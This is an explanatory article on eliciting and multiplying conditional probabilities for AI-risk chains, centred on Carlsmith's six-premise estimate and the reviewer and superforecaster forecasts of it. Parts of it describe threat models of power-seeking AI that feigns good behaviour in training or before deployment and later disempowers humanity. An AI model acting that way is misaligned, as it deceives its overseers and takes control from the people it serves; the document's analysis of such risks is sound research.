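# Eliciting Probabilities for Linked Claims about Transformative AI

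## Subjective probability and the arithmetic of a chain

People who estimate the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often write down an ordered set of claims: developers build AI systems of a certain power, some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and those systems take control away from people. They estimate, or ask experts to estimate, the probability of each claim assuming all the earlier ones are true, and then multiply the probabilities. The set of claims is a chain, each claim is a link, and the result of the multiplication is the chain product. The main alternative is a direct estimate, which is a single probability for the final outcome.

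### What "transformative AI" means

The first link in many chains is the claim that some very powerful kind of AI, often called transformative AI, will exist by a given year. Holden Karnofsky defined the term in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry notes that this definition concerns effects on the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead refers to systems with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Narrower systems could therefore be transformative without being AGI, and an AGI would not be transformative if it went unused.

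Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers underestimate how large a change Karnofsky's definition requires, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

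Other writers set different thresholds for transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying how much change is radical. They propose three levels of transformation, which they illustrate with historical examples. Nuclear weapons irreversibly changed one important domain, electricity spread through the whole economy, and the industrial revolution altered the course of civilisation.

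Some definitions of transformative AI set a numerical threshold. The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) counted AI as transformative if it replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). They give a looser description in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, borrowing the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) sets a stricter standard, which many amazing systems would not meet. Its low probability applies to meeting that standard by 2043, and it uses the same framework to argue that transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

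Forecasters also differ over which event they are dating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

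In a chain, the definition used in the first claim also affects the probabilities of the later claims. A stricter first claim gets a lower probability, but it can raise the later ones, since systems that meet a stricter definition have more power to do damage. It therefore makes little sense to combine the first number from one person's chain with the later numbers from another's without checking that both people had the same systems in mind.

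### Why the numbers come from experts

Insurers can count past house fires, but there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives this lack of historical data on new capabilities and failures as the reason for turning to expert elicitation, the formal questioning of specialists about how likely events are. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with the most advanced AI even the list is incomplete, because nobody has yet imagined many of the harms.

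The claims also depend on one another. How likely AI systems are to seek power depends on what kind of systems developers build, and how much damage follows depends on both. Separate statistics on each claim, even if they existed, would not capture these connections, but a specialist can at least try to reason through them.

Forecasters will get no feedback on a claim about 2070 for decades, and some judgments can never be checked. If nobody builds the systems in the first link, there will be no way to learn whether a forecaster was right about how those systems would have behaved. The worst outcomes might also leave nobody to check the forecasts.

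Experts may still be poor at this task. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that there are few suitable experts, and that too few people know both AI development and the fields where harm might occur. Sarma and colleagues note that experts necessarily lack a track record of predicting AGI. The main reason to ask them is that there is no better alternative.

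### Degrees of belief, bets and odds

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes a claim. "There is a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2040" states one. A 30% chance of rain can instead describe a frequency, meaning that it rains on three in ten days like this one, but transformative AI by 2040 has no such repeated cases to count. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a subjective probability as a statement about the assessor's beliefs given the knowledge available, and suggests comparing it with familiar chance events such as coin flips or dice. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 1 in 6 should be as confident of it as of rolling a four on a fair die.

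Philosophers have long tied subjective probability to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a version in which a person's degree of belief in a claim is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.20 means a degree of belief of 20%. If the person's buying and selling prices differ, that suggests their opinion is a range rather than a single number.

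Literal bets work badly for catastrophes because the winner may be unable to spend the prize. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair for a bet, whether or not anyone places it.

Bettors often express probabilities as odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, here 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. "1 in 5", a probability, is easy to confuse with "1 to 4", the odds for the same belief. The two scales nearly agree for rare events, since 1% is 1 to 99, but they differ greatly near certainty. 99% is 99 to 1 and 99.9% is 999 to 1, so a rise of 0.9 percentage points multiplies the odds by about ten.

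### Coherence and calibration

Probabilities are never negative, a certain claim has probability 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A person whose probabilities follow these rules is coherent. Some authors define the word this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*.

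The standard argument for coherence is that people with incoherent probabilities can accept bets that are certain to lose them money. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to the claim that an American company builds the first transformative AI, 20% to the claim that a Chinese company does, and 40% to the claim that one or the other does. The last figure ought to be 50%. A bettor pays the forecaster 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if either claim is true, then sells the forecaster separate one-dollar bets on the two claims for 30 and 20 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the bettor keeps 10 cents. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. A converse theorem shows that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose probabilities are coherent.

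Coherence is still a weak requirement, because a person's beliefs can be coherent and bear no relation to the world.

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that claims given a 20% probability come true about 20% of the time. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces an example from 1920 with 123 weather forecasts grouped by similar probability. The forecasters put the chance of rain between 40% and 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A single forecast could not have shown this, because a 45% forecast followed by rain may have been excellent or poor. A chain of claims that ends in a single catastrophe has the same problem, since it supplies at most one outcome to check.

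*On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Under the paper's assumptions, a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated over a long enough run, so a failure means that something the forecaster was certain of did not happen. But a forecaster can pass the check without being useful. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day. *Calibeating* (2022) observes this of a similar pair. Only the first forecaster helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

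### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The numbers in a chain are conditional probabilities. P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. An unconditional probability, P(B), assumes no other claim. The definition is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero.

With a fair die, the probability of rolling a 1 given that the roll is odd is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. An odd roll can only be 1, 3 or 5, and these are equally likely.

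Multiply both sides of the definition by P(A), and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). For a third claim, treat "A and B" as a single claim and apply the same step again: P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C | A and B). Substituting the first result into the second gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each further claim adds one factor, the probability of that claim given that all the earlier ones are true. The rule holds however the claims influence one another, because the conditional probabilities account for any dependence between them.

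Here is an AI example with invented numbers, in which every claim concerns the period up to 2060:

- A: developers build AI systems that plan and act better than skilled humans in fields such as science and strategy. P(A) = 0.6.
- B: some deployed systems of this kind seek power in ways that their developers did not intend. P(B | A) = 0.5.
- C: nearly all people permanently lose any say over how the world is run. P(C | A and B) = 0.2.

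The chain product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6%.

A forecaster who multiplies unconditional probabilities instead gets an answer that is too low. B cannot happen without A, so P(B) is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The unconditional probability of C, worked out below, is 0.083. The product is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.083, or about 1.5%, a quarter of the right answer. The forecaster has counted the same doubt several times. The 40% chance that nobody builds the systems should lower only the first number, but it also lowers the second and third, which should be conditional on the systems being built. Few people would do this on purpose, but a milder form of the mistake is easy to make because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier claims have come true. Carlsmith (2021) raises this worry about his own chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

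Multiplying unconditional probabilities can also give too high a result. Suppose one claim is that a serious AI accident happens by 2035, another is that governments still leave AI developers unregulated in 2040, and each has an unconditional probability of 0.5. An accident would probably bring regulation, so the probability of the second claim might fall to 0.3 given the first. The probability that both are true is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, whereas multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 0.25. The two methods agree only when the truth of one claim doesn't affect the probability of the other.

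Multiplying the odds of each step in a chain does not give the odds of the whole chain. In the example with A, B and C, the odds are 1.5, 1 and 0.25, and their product, 0.375, converts to a meaningless probability of 27%. Odds are useful, however, for revising a belief in light of evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds on A by the ratio of the evidence's probability if A is true to its probability if A is false. If some early sign is three times as likely when A is true as when A is false, odds of 1.5 become 4.5, and the probability of A rises from 60% to about 82%.

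### Other routes to the same outcome

The 6% is the probability that A, B and C all happen. It is not the probability of C, because people could lose their say over the world in other ways. A small group might use obedient AI systems to seize power, or a dictatorship might spread without advanced AI.

The law of total probability covers these cases. C happens either together with A or without it, and the two possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add. Rewriting each one as a product gives:

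P(C) = P(C | A)P(A) + P(C | not A)P(not A).

The same step splits the cases where A is true by whether B is also true. Suppose the forecaster puts C at 5% if developers build the systems but no system seeks power, and at 2% if nobody builds them.

| What happens before C | Its probability | Probability of C in that case | Contribution to P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| A but not B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
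| Not A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.083 |

The chain product is only the first row. The other rows can add to it but not reduce it, because probabilities are never negative, so the chain product is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome. Carlsmith makes the same point about his six-link estimate, noting that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe before 2070 even if some of his premises were false.

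The bound is a test of whether one person's probabilities are coherent. Someone with a chain product of 6% and a direct estimate of 4% for the same outcome has contradicted themselves, and at least one of the numbers has to change. A direct estimate of 8% is consistent with the same product, provided the person puts about two percentage points on the other routes. Passing the test does not make the numbers accurate, since a forecaster who puts the links too high can get a product above any sensible figure for the risk.

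## The six-premise estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

Carlsmith published the best-documented chain of claims about advanced AI in April 2021, while he worked at Open Philanthropy. It has six links and ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith uses that term loosely for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Extinction would count, and so might a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. He gave a probability and a reason for each link, and between 2021 and 2023 twelve reviewers and a team of superforecasters gave their own probabilities for his claims. All these estimates predate much of the recent progress in AI.

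### Carlsmith's claims and his reasons for them

The six premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. A chess program plans, but its model covers only the board, so it is not strategically aware in this sense.

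Carlsmith calls the links premises. The short names in the table come from the form that his reviewers later filled in.

| Link | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the links above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways after deployment are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
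| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases his timelines estimate on other Open Philanthropy research into AI progress and on expert opinion, and does not argue for it in the report. He invites readers with different forecasts to substitute their own.

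He puts incentives at 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many tasks that people want AI to do. These abilities might also emerge as by-products when developers make systems more sophisticated. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the same work.

Carlsmith gives reasons both for and against expecting alignment to be difficult. Developers search for systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives behind that behaviour. He therefore expects it to be very hard to build a useful system that would not seek power under any conditions. But the claim covers only the conditions a system meets after deployment, and developers can restrict those conditions, monitor the system and train it heavily against visible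 power-seeking.

The dangerous systems must also look attractive enough to deploy. A system might pretend to be better behaved than it is, but Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific behaviour that requires the system to care about its own deployment and to escape detection. A company might also deploy a system it knows is risky, because the system is profitable or competitors are pressing ahead. He gives this premise a probability of 40%.

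If all of this holds, Carlsmith gives high-impact failures a 65% probability, because some developers could build dangerous systems more easily than safe ones and would have strong reasons to use them. Many companies and governments, some more cautious than others, would be deciding whether to use such systems, and he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. However, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warning shots, and everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

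Carlsmith gives disempowerment only 40% because even a disaster of that size would fall far short of ending human control, especially if AI improves gradually. He says he has not thought much about his final estimate, 95%.

### How firm the 5% was

Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". Low probabilities for the premises gave a product of about 0.1%, and high ones gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In an appendix, he reworded the argument, using fewer premises or premises about things going well, and tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

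He had two further doubts that were not about any single link. The whole argument felt like one very specific way that events could go, and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. The people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues unusually worried about it, and he found it difficult to correct for their influence.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. His note gives no new numbers for the links, so readers can't tell whether he now expected APS systems sooner, thought alignment was harder, or changed his mind about something else. Moderate changes would have been enough, since raising timelines from 65% to 80%, alignment difficulty from 40% to 55%, and disempowerment from 40% to 50% brings the product to 11%.

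### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside researchers to review a draft of the report, and Carlsmith collected their reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Twelve reviewers agreed to publication, two of them anonymously. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

The reviewers read the report and then filled in a form. One published copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, contains the answers of Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. He commented on each part of the argument and gave each link a rough probability conditional on all the earlier links. The form then lists Carlsmith's six numbers and their 5% product before the question about overall risk.

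Reviewers therefore knew Carlsmith's overall figure before they gave their own, which may have moved some answers closer to his. Four of the eleven who gave a number for incentives chose exactly his 80%, though they may simply have agreed with him.

The table shows seven of the twelve sets of answers.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
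|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
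| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Six of the twelve put the overall risk at 2% or less, and three put it at 30% or more. The twelve were not a random sample of any profession, so these proportions do not show what AI researchers or philosophers in general believed.

Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thought APS systems were as likely as not by 2030. He also thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur for many reasons. His overall estimate of 65% is well above the 44% that comes from multiplying his probabilities for the premises, partly because he suspected that splitting an estimate into many stages makes it too low.

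Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. He also doubted that people would lose power permanently. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to the mathematical results that other researchers had offered in support of instrumental convergence.

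Garfinkel also found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report, but his most important disagreement with Carlsmith was about alignment difficulty. Carlsmith had argued that safety is an extra requirement, since it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely. Garfinkel replied in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that some failures are much less natural than others. Trousers can be made to explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces exploding ones. He considered it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers.

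He added that if people train a system by rewarding behaviour they like, it could become competent at seizing power only if the trainers first rewarded many stages of visibly bad behaviour. Carlsmith answered that his main worry is a system that behaves well during training because it plans to seek power later. By rewarding that good behaviour, trainers would reinforce the bad motive behind it. Garfinkel accepted that planning might make such a change harder to notice, but was unsure how much risk it added.

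Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, estimated the risk in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* using the three-link version from Carlsmith's appendix instead of all six links. He gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible, 95% to alignment being much harder than building attractive but dangerous systems, and 95% to those systems disempowering people on a catastrophic scale. The product is 77%, which he thought somewhat too low.

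Most of his remaining hope for survival came from the possibility that the technology would take longer than he expected. He had in mind an AI that could kill everyone at once, for example with self-spreading nanomachines, so he thought failures large enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from were unlikely.

### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Few of these reviewers had a long public record of scored forecasts. To get estimates from people who did, Open Philanthropy arranged a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with top records on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics.

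Twenty-one superforecasters, each working alone, filled in nearly the same form in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten of them as experts on AI. All 21 then moved to a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge one another and revise their numbers. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. The final figure for each question is the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

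| Link | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters' final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The overall 1% is the median of the forecasters' own overall answers. Multiplying the medians for the six premises gives about 0.2%.

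The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible, in demand and hard to align, but lower probabilities for the later premises. They doubted that these systems would cause a trillion dollars of damage, and thought it very unlikely that damage on that scale would end in human disempowerment. They put that at 5%, an eighth of his figure. The overall estimates, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, don't show that the superforecasters gave higher probabilities for the first three premises.

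Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. In September 2022 they ranged from 5% to 91.5% for timelines and from 0.001% to 100% for high-impact failures. By May 2023 the medians for the first three links had risen and those for the last three had fallen. It is hard to say why, because the forecasters had talked to one another, new people had joined, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between.

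In October 2023, Carlsmith said the results had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he gave no new overall number. He had not moved far towards the superforecasters, partly because their written arguments had changed his mind very little. He was also unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on long-run questions, where their record is less proven, and he had assumed from the start that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. That last reason is fair only if he had allowed for a gap of about this size, and he acknowledged that he had not written down a prediction beforehand.

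He has since conceded a different weakness, which is that his report paid little attention to the trade-offs facing an AI that is not yet powerful enough to be sure of winning. Such an AI might decide that trying to take power was not worth the risk. This bears mainly on the premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment, where the superforecasters' probabilities were furthest below his.

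### Disagreements that the overall number hides

Wallace, a philosopher, and the anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance by 2070, but gave high-impact failures a 95% chance if the earlier premises held. The engineer was 90% confident that APS systems would be feasible but gave high-impact failures only a 10% chance, expecting warning shots and feedback to prevent them.

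Their answers imply very different levels of danger once the systems can be built. Multiplying the probabilities of the four links after timelines gives a 17% chance of disempowerment for Wallace and about 4% for the engineer. If APS systems turned out to be feasible by 2030, Wallace would have to raise his overall estimate roughly tenfold, while the engineer's would barely change.

The separate numbers also show where people disagree. The products of Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's links differ by a factor of about two million, yet the two men nearly agreed on timelines and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Their answers differ by a factor of 750 on alignment difficulty, 190 on disempowerment, 4.5 on incentives, and 3 on high-impact failures. Evidence about whether ordinary training produces systems that seek power would therefore do much more to settle their dispute than evidence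 about the speed of AI progress, which would barely help.

This only works if both people have the same claims in mind, and several answers suggest that they often did not.

### Vague terms and an ethical premise

Carlsmith warned that his claims were too imprecise for something like a prediction market. He encouraged others to write more precise versions but noted that overly precise wording can leave out scenarios that ought to count.

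One superforecaster in the Good Judgment project gave two forecasts for every link, each based on a different reading of "strategic awareness." The extra forecasts were distorting the medians for September 2022, so Carlsmith averaged the two forecasts for each link. These averages are hard to interpret because they combine answers to different questions, but with 21 forecasters, averaging cannot have affected the medians much.

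Soares avoided the definition and used his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about. He warned that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith might come from this difference.

"Strong incentives" has no stated threshold either. In a later online exchange, one reader suggested that a reasonable threshold would be spending more than $1 billion a year on building APS systems, and thought developers had already passed any sensible threshold. Another reader had a much larger sum in mind and gave the claim a probability of 90% to 95%, not higher, because some other kind of AI might be more competitive by the time APS systems were feasible.

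The trillion-dollar threshold did not give Garfinkel a clear event to imagine, even though it looks more precise. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* he listed a financial crash, a pandemic, a wasteful policy and costly political unrest as possible forms of the damage. Some of these would require a far more frightening AI than others, so a forecaster's estimate of the chance that humans then lose control depends on which one they picture. He would have preferred to skip the link and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the claim was ambiguous, and added that AI systems could outgrow human institutions without causing any damage. Disempowerment would then happen even though the previous link was false.

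Garfinkel was also unsure what counted as disempowerment. He asked whether the world of Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, full of computer emulations of human minds, would qualify. Carlsmith replied that it would be something of an edge case if the emulations had gained nearly all the power through voluntary trade, but most people would not have wanted that outcome on reflection.

The definition of the AI also mattered. Good Judgment's forecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. Both estimates can be right, because the thresholds differ and a technology can be feasible before anyone builds it. It is less clear whether those differences justify so large a gap.

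The catastrophe link has a deeper problem, because forecasters' answers depend partly on what they value. Two forecasters could agree on every physical detail of a future that AI systems run and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Tarsney, a philosopher, thought it plausible that in some of these futures people ought to have handed over power anyway. Garfinkel suggested that a ruling AI might resemble a mostly benign dictator, or that losing power by accident could be better than keeping it if people would otherwise have mistreated conscious AI systems. Carlsmith also invites readers to use their own definition of existential catastrophe, so reviewers who did so were judging different claims.

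In September 2022, nine of the 21 superforecasters gave the catastrophe link a probability of 95% or more, eight gave it 20% or less, and only four were in between. Few of them may therefore have held a view close to the final median of 40%. Carlsmith regards this link as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and was especially reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on it.

A reader who wants a forecast of events can stop the chain at disempowerment and leave out the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This raises Carlsmith's estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%, because he was nearly certain of that premise. It roughly doubles the estimate of Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the twelve reviewers, from 0.5% to about 1%. Aschenbrenner thought that AI systems which escaped correction would probably have values close to human ones, or even better, and gave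 the premise 50%.

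## How conditional probabilities are elicited

Carlsmith's reviewers and Good Judgment's superforecasters were all asked how likely a premise is if the earlier ones are true. Asking directly is the simplest way to obtain a conditional probability, but people often answer such questions badly. Researchers have developed other ways of asking that make the assumption easier to imagine or contradictions easier to spot.

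### Ways of asking about one link

The answer to the direct question, "Assuming A is true, how likely is B?", can be used in the chain product as it is. But forecasters have to set aside their doubts about A, and nobody can tell from the answer whether they did.

An interviewer can instead ask for the probability of A and the probability that A and B are both true, then divide. A forecaster who answers 40% and 10% implies that P(B | A) is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. Economist Robin Hanson's *Conditional Markets* applies the same idea to prediction markets. Traders buy and sell one contract that pays $1 if American troops move and another that pays $1 if troops move and there is a war. If the contracts trade at 40 cents and 10 cents, the implied probability of war given a troop movement is 25%. When A is unlikely, small errors in either answer can change the result a lot. Answers of 2% and 1% imply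 a conditional probability of 50%, but raising the 1% to 1.5% lifts it to 75%.

Some interviewers ask for counts. The forecaster imagines 100 worlds that fit everything they know, then states in how many A is true and in how many of those B is also true. With Carlsmith's numbers, 65 worlds remain after his first premise and about 5 after all six. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways to elicit how uncertain quantities depend on one another. It reports that frequencies made questions about single quantities easier and the answers more accurate, but that there was too little research to say whether wording matters in the same way for linked quantities. A hundred worlds are too few to express very small risks, such as Thorstad's overall estimate of 0.00002%, which corresponds to one world in five million.

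The counts can also go into a joint probability table, which has a cell for every combination of A and B. Here is one with invented numbers:

| Out of 100 imagined worlds | AI systems take control | They do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI accident first | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| No major accident | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The probability of a takeover given an accident is 4 / 40, or 10%. Every other conditional probability for the two claims comes from the same four cells, so the answers cannot contradict one another.

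Before giving a number, forecasters can also describe a world in which the earlier links hold. They might write down when developers built the systems, which companies or governments own them, and what people learned from earlier failures. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey provides scenarios for some of its questions. A forecaster who describes one vivid scenario may answer for that scenario alone, although the earlier links could hold in many ways. To avoid this, forecasters can describe several scenarios and average their answers, weighting each by the scenario's probability. Suppose that, if powerful AI arrives, it has a 30% chance of coming in a sudden jump and a 70% chance of coming gradually. If the next link has a 60% chance after a jump and a 20% chance after gradual progress, its conditional probability is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%.

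### What experiments have measured

In *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) checked people's conditional probabilities against the rules of probability in several controlled settings and found frequent violations. Consistency depended on whether people were asked for the probability of an effect given its cause or of a cause given its effect, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely. Giving people a joint probability table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers.

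Asking for a joint probability on its own works badly, so the table seems to help because it displays the numbers together. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared the accuracy of six methods in two experiments. The participants, who were MBA students according to Werner and colleagues, judged pairs of quantities for which real data existed, such as people's height and weight or the prices of two stocks. Joint probabilities were the least accurate. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Participants rated the questions about joint and conditional probabilities as the hardest.

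The most accurate method was to ask for the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. It was also the easiest, and it did not produce mathematically impossible answers. Clemen and colleagues found that training and experience with the variables helped somewhat, and that averaging one person's answers from several methods could also help.

A correlation can be converted into a conditional probability. If two claims each have a 50% chance, P(B | A) equals 0.5 plus half the correlation, so a correlation of 0.64 gives 82%. However, forecasters should not necessarily give correlations for Carlsmith's premises. The students had seen many people of different heights and weights, but nobody has seen a large sample of civilisations that built APS systems. Werner and colleagues caution that most tests of this method used similarly simple examples, and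 cite other studies in which even trained statisticians judged correlations poorly.

Words are another option. In the analysis of human error at industrial plants, a method called THERP asks how strongly one failure depends on another and converts the answer with a formula:

P(B | A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1).

K is 1 for high dependence, 6 for medium and 19 for low. If B has an unconditional probability of 10%, these values give conditional probabilities of 55%, 23% and 14.5%. The conversion is arbitrary, but Werner and colleagues report that people find verbal scales intuitive and that a seven-point scale did well on both accuracy and coherence.

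### Six numbers or sixty-three

A six-link chain needs only six numbers. They give the probability that every link holds and the probability that the chain first breaks at each link, but they don't cover what happens after a break. Carlsmith's six numbers, for example, can't be used to calculate how likely people are to lose power if no trillion-dollar failure comes first.

To answer every such question, a forecaster would need the full joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of true and false claims. Six claims have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but the forecaster only has to estimate 63 probabilities because all 64 must add up to 1. Using conditional probabilities requires the same number of estimates. The first claim needs one, the second needs two (one if the first is true and one if it is false), the third needs four, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32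 = 63. Carlsmith's argument would need fewer because some of its combinations are impossible, such as deploying systems that nobody can build.

A Bayesian network often needs far fewer numbers than the full distribution. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each claim from its parents, the claims that directly influence it. Each claim also has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of its parents being true or false. If every claim in a six-link chain has only the previous claim as a parent, the network needs 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 numbers. This saving depends on a strong assumption, which implies, for example, that once a forecaster knows whether APS systems are hard to align, learning how strong the incentives to build them were would not change the probability of high-impact failures.

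The tables grow quickly when claims have several parents. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a model of British pollinators for which ten experts each estimated 32 values. The modellers had planned more detailed categories but cut them to finish in time. The same problem arises in AI risk modelling. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a model of ransomware attacks with ten risk factors, each judged at five levels of AI capability, so each expert has to give 50 sets of estimates and reasons.

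One way to reduce the work is to make each question quicker to answer. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) had cancer specialists mark their answers on a scale labelled with both numbers and words, and obtained many probabilities in little time. Another way is to ask fewer questions and calculate the missing rows.

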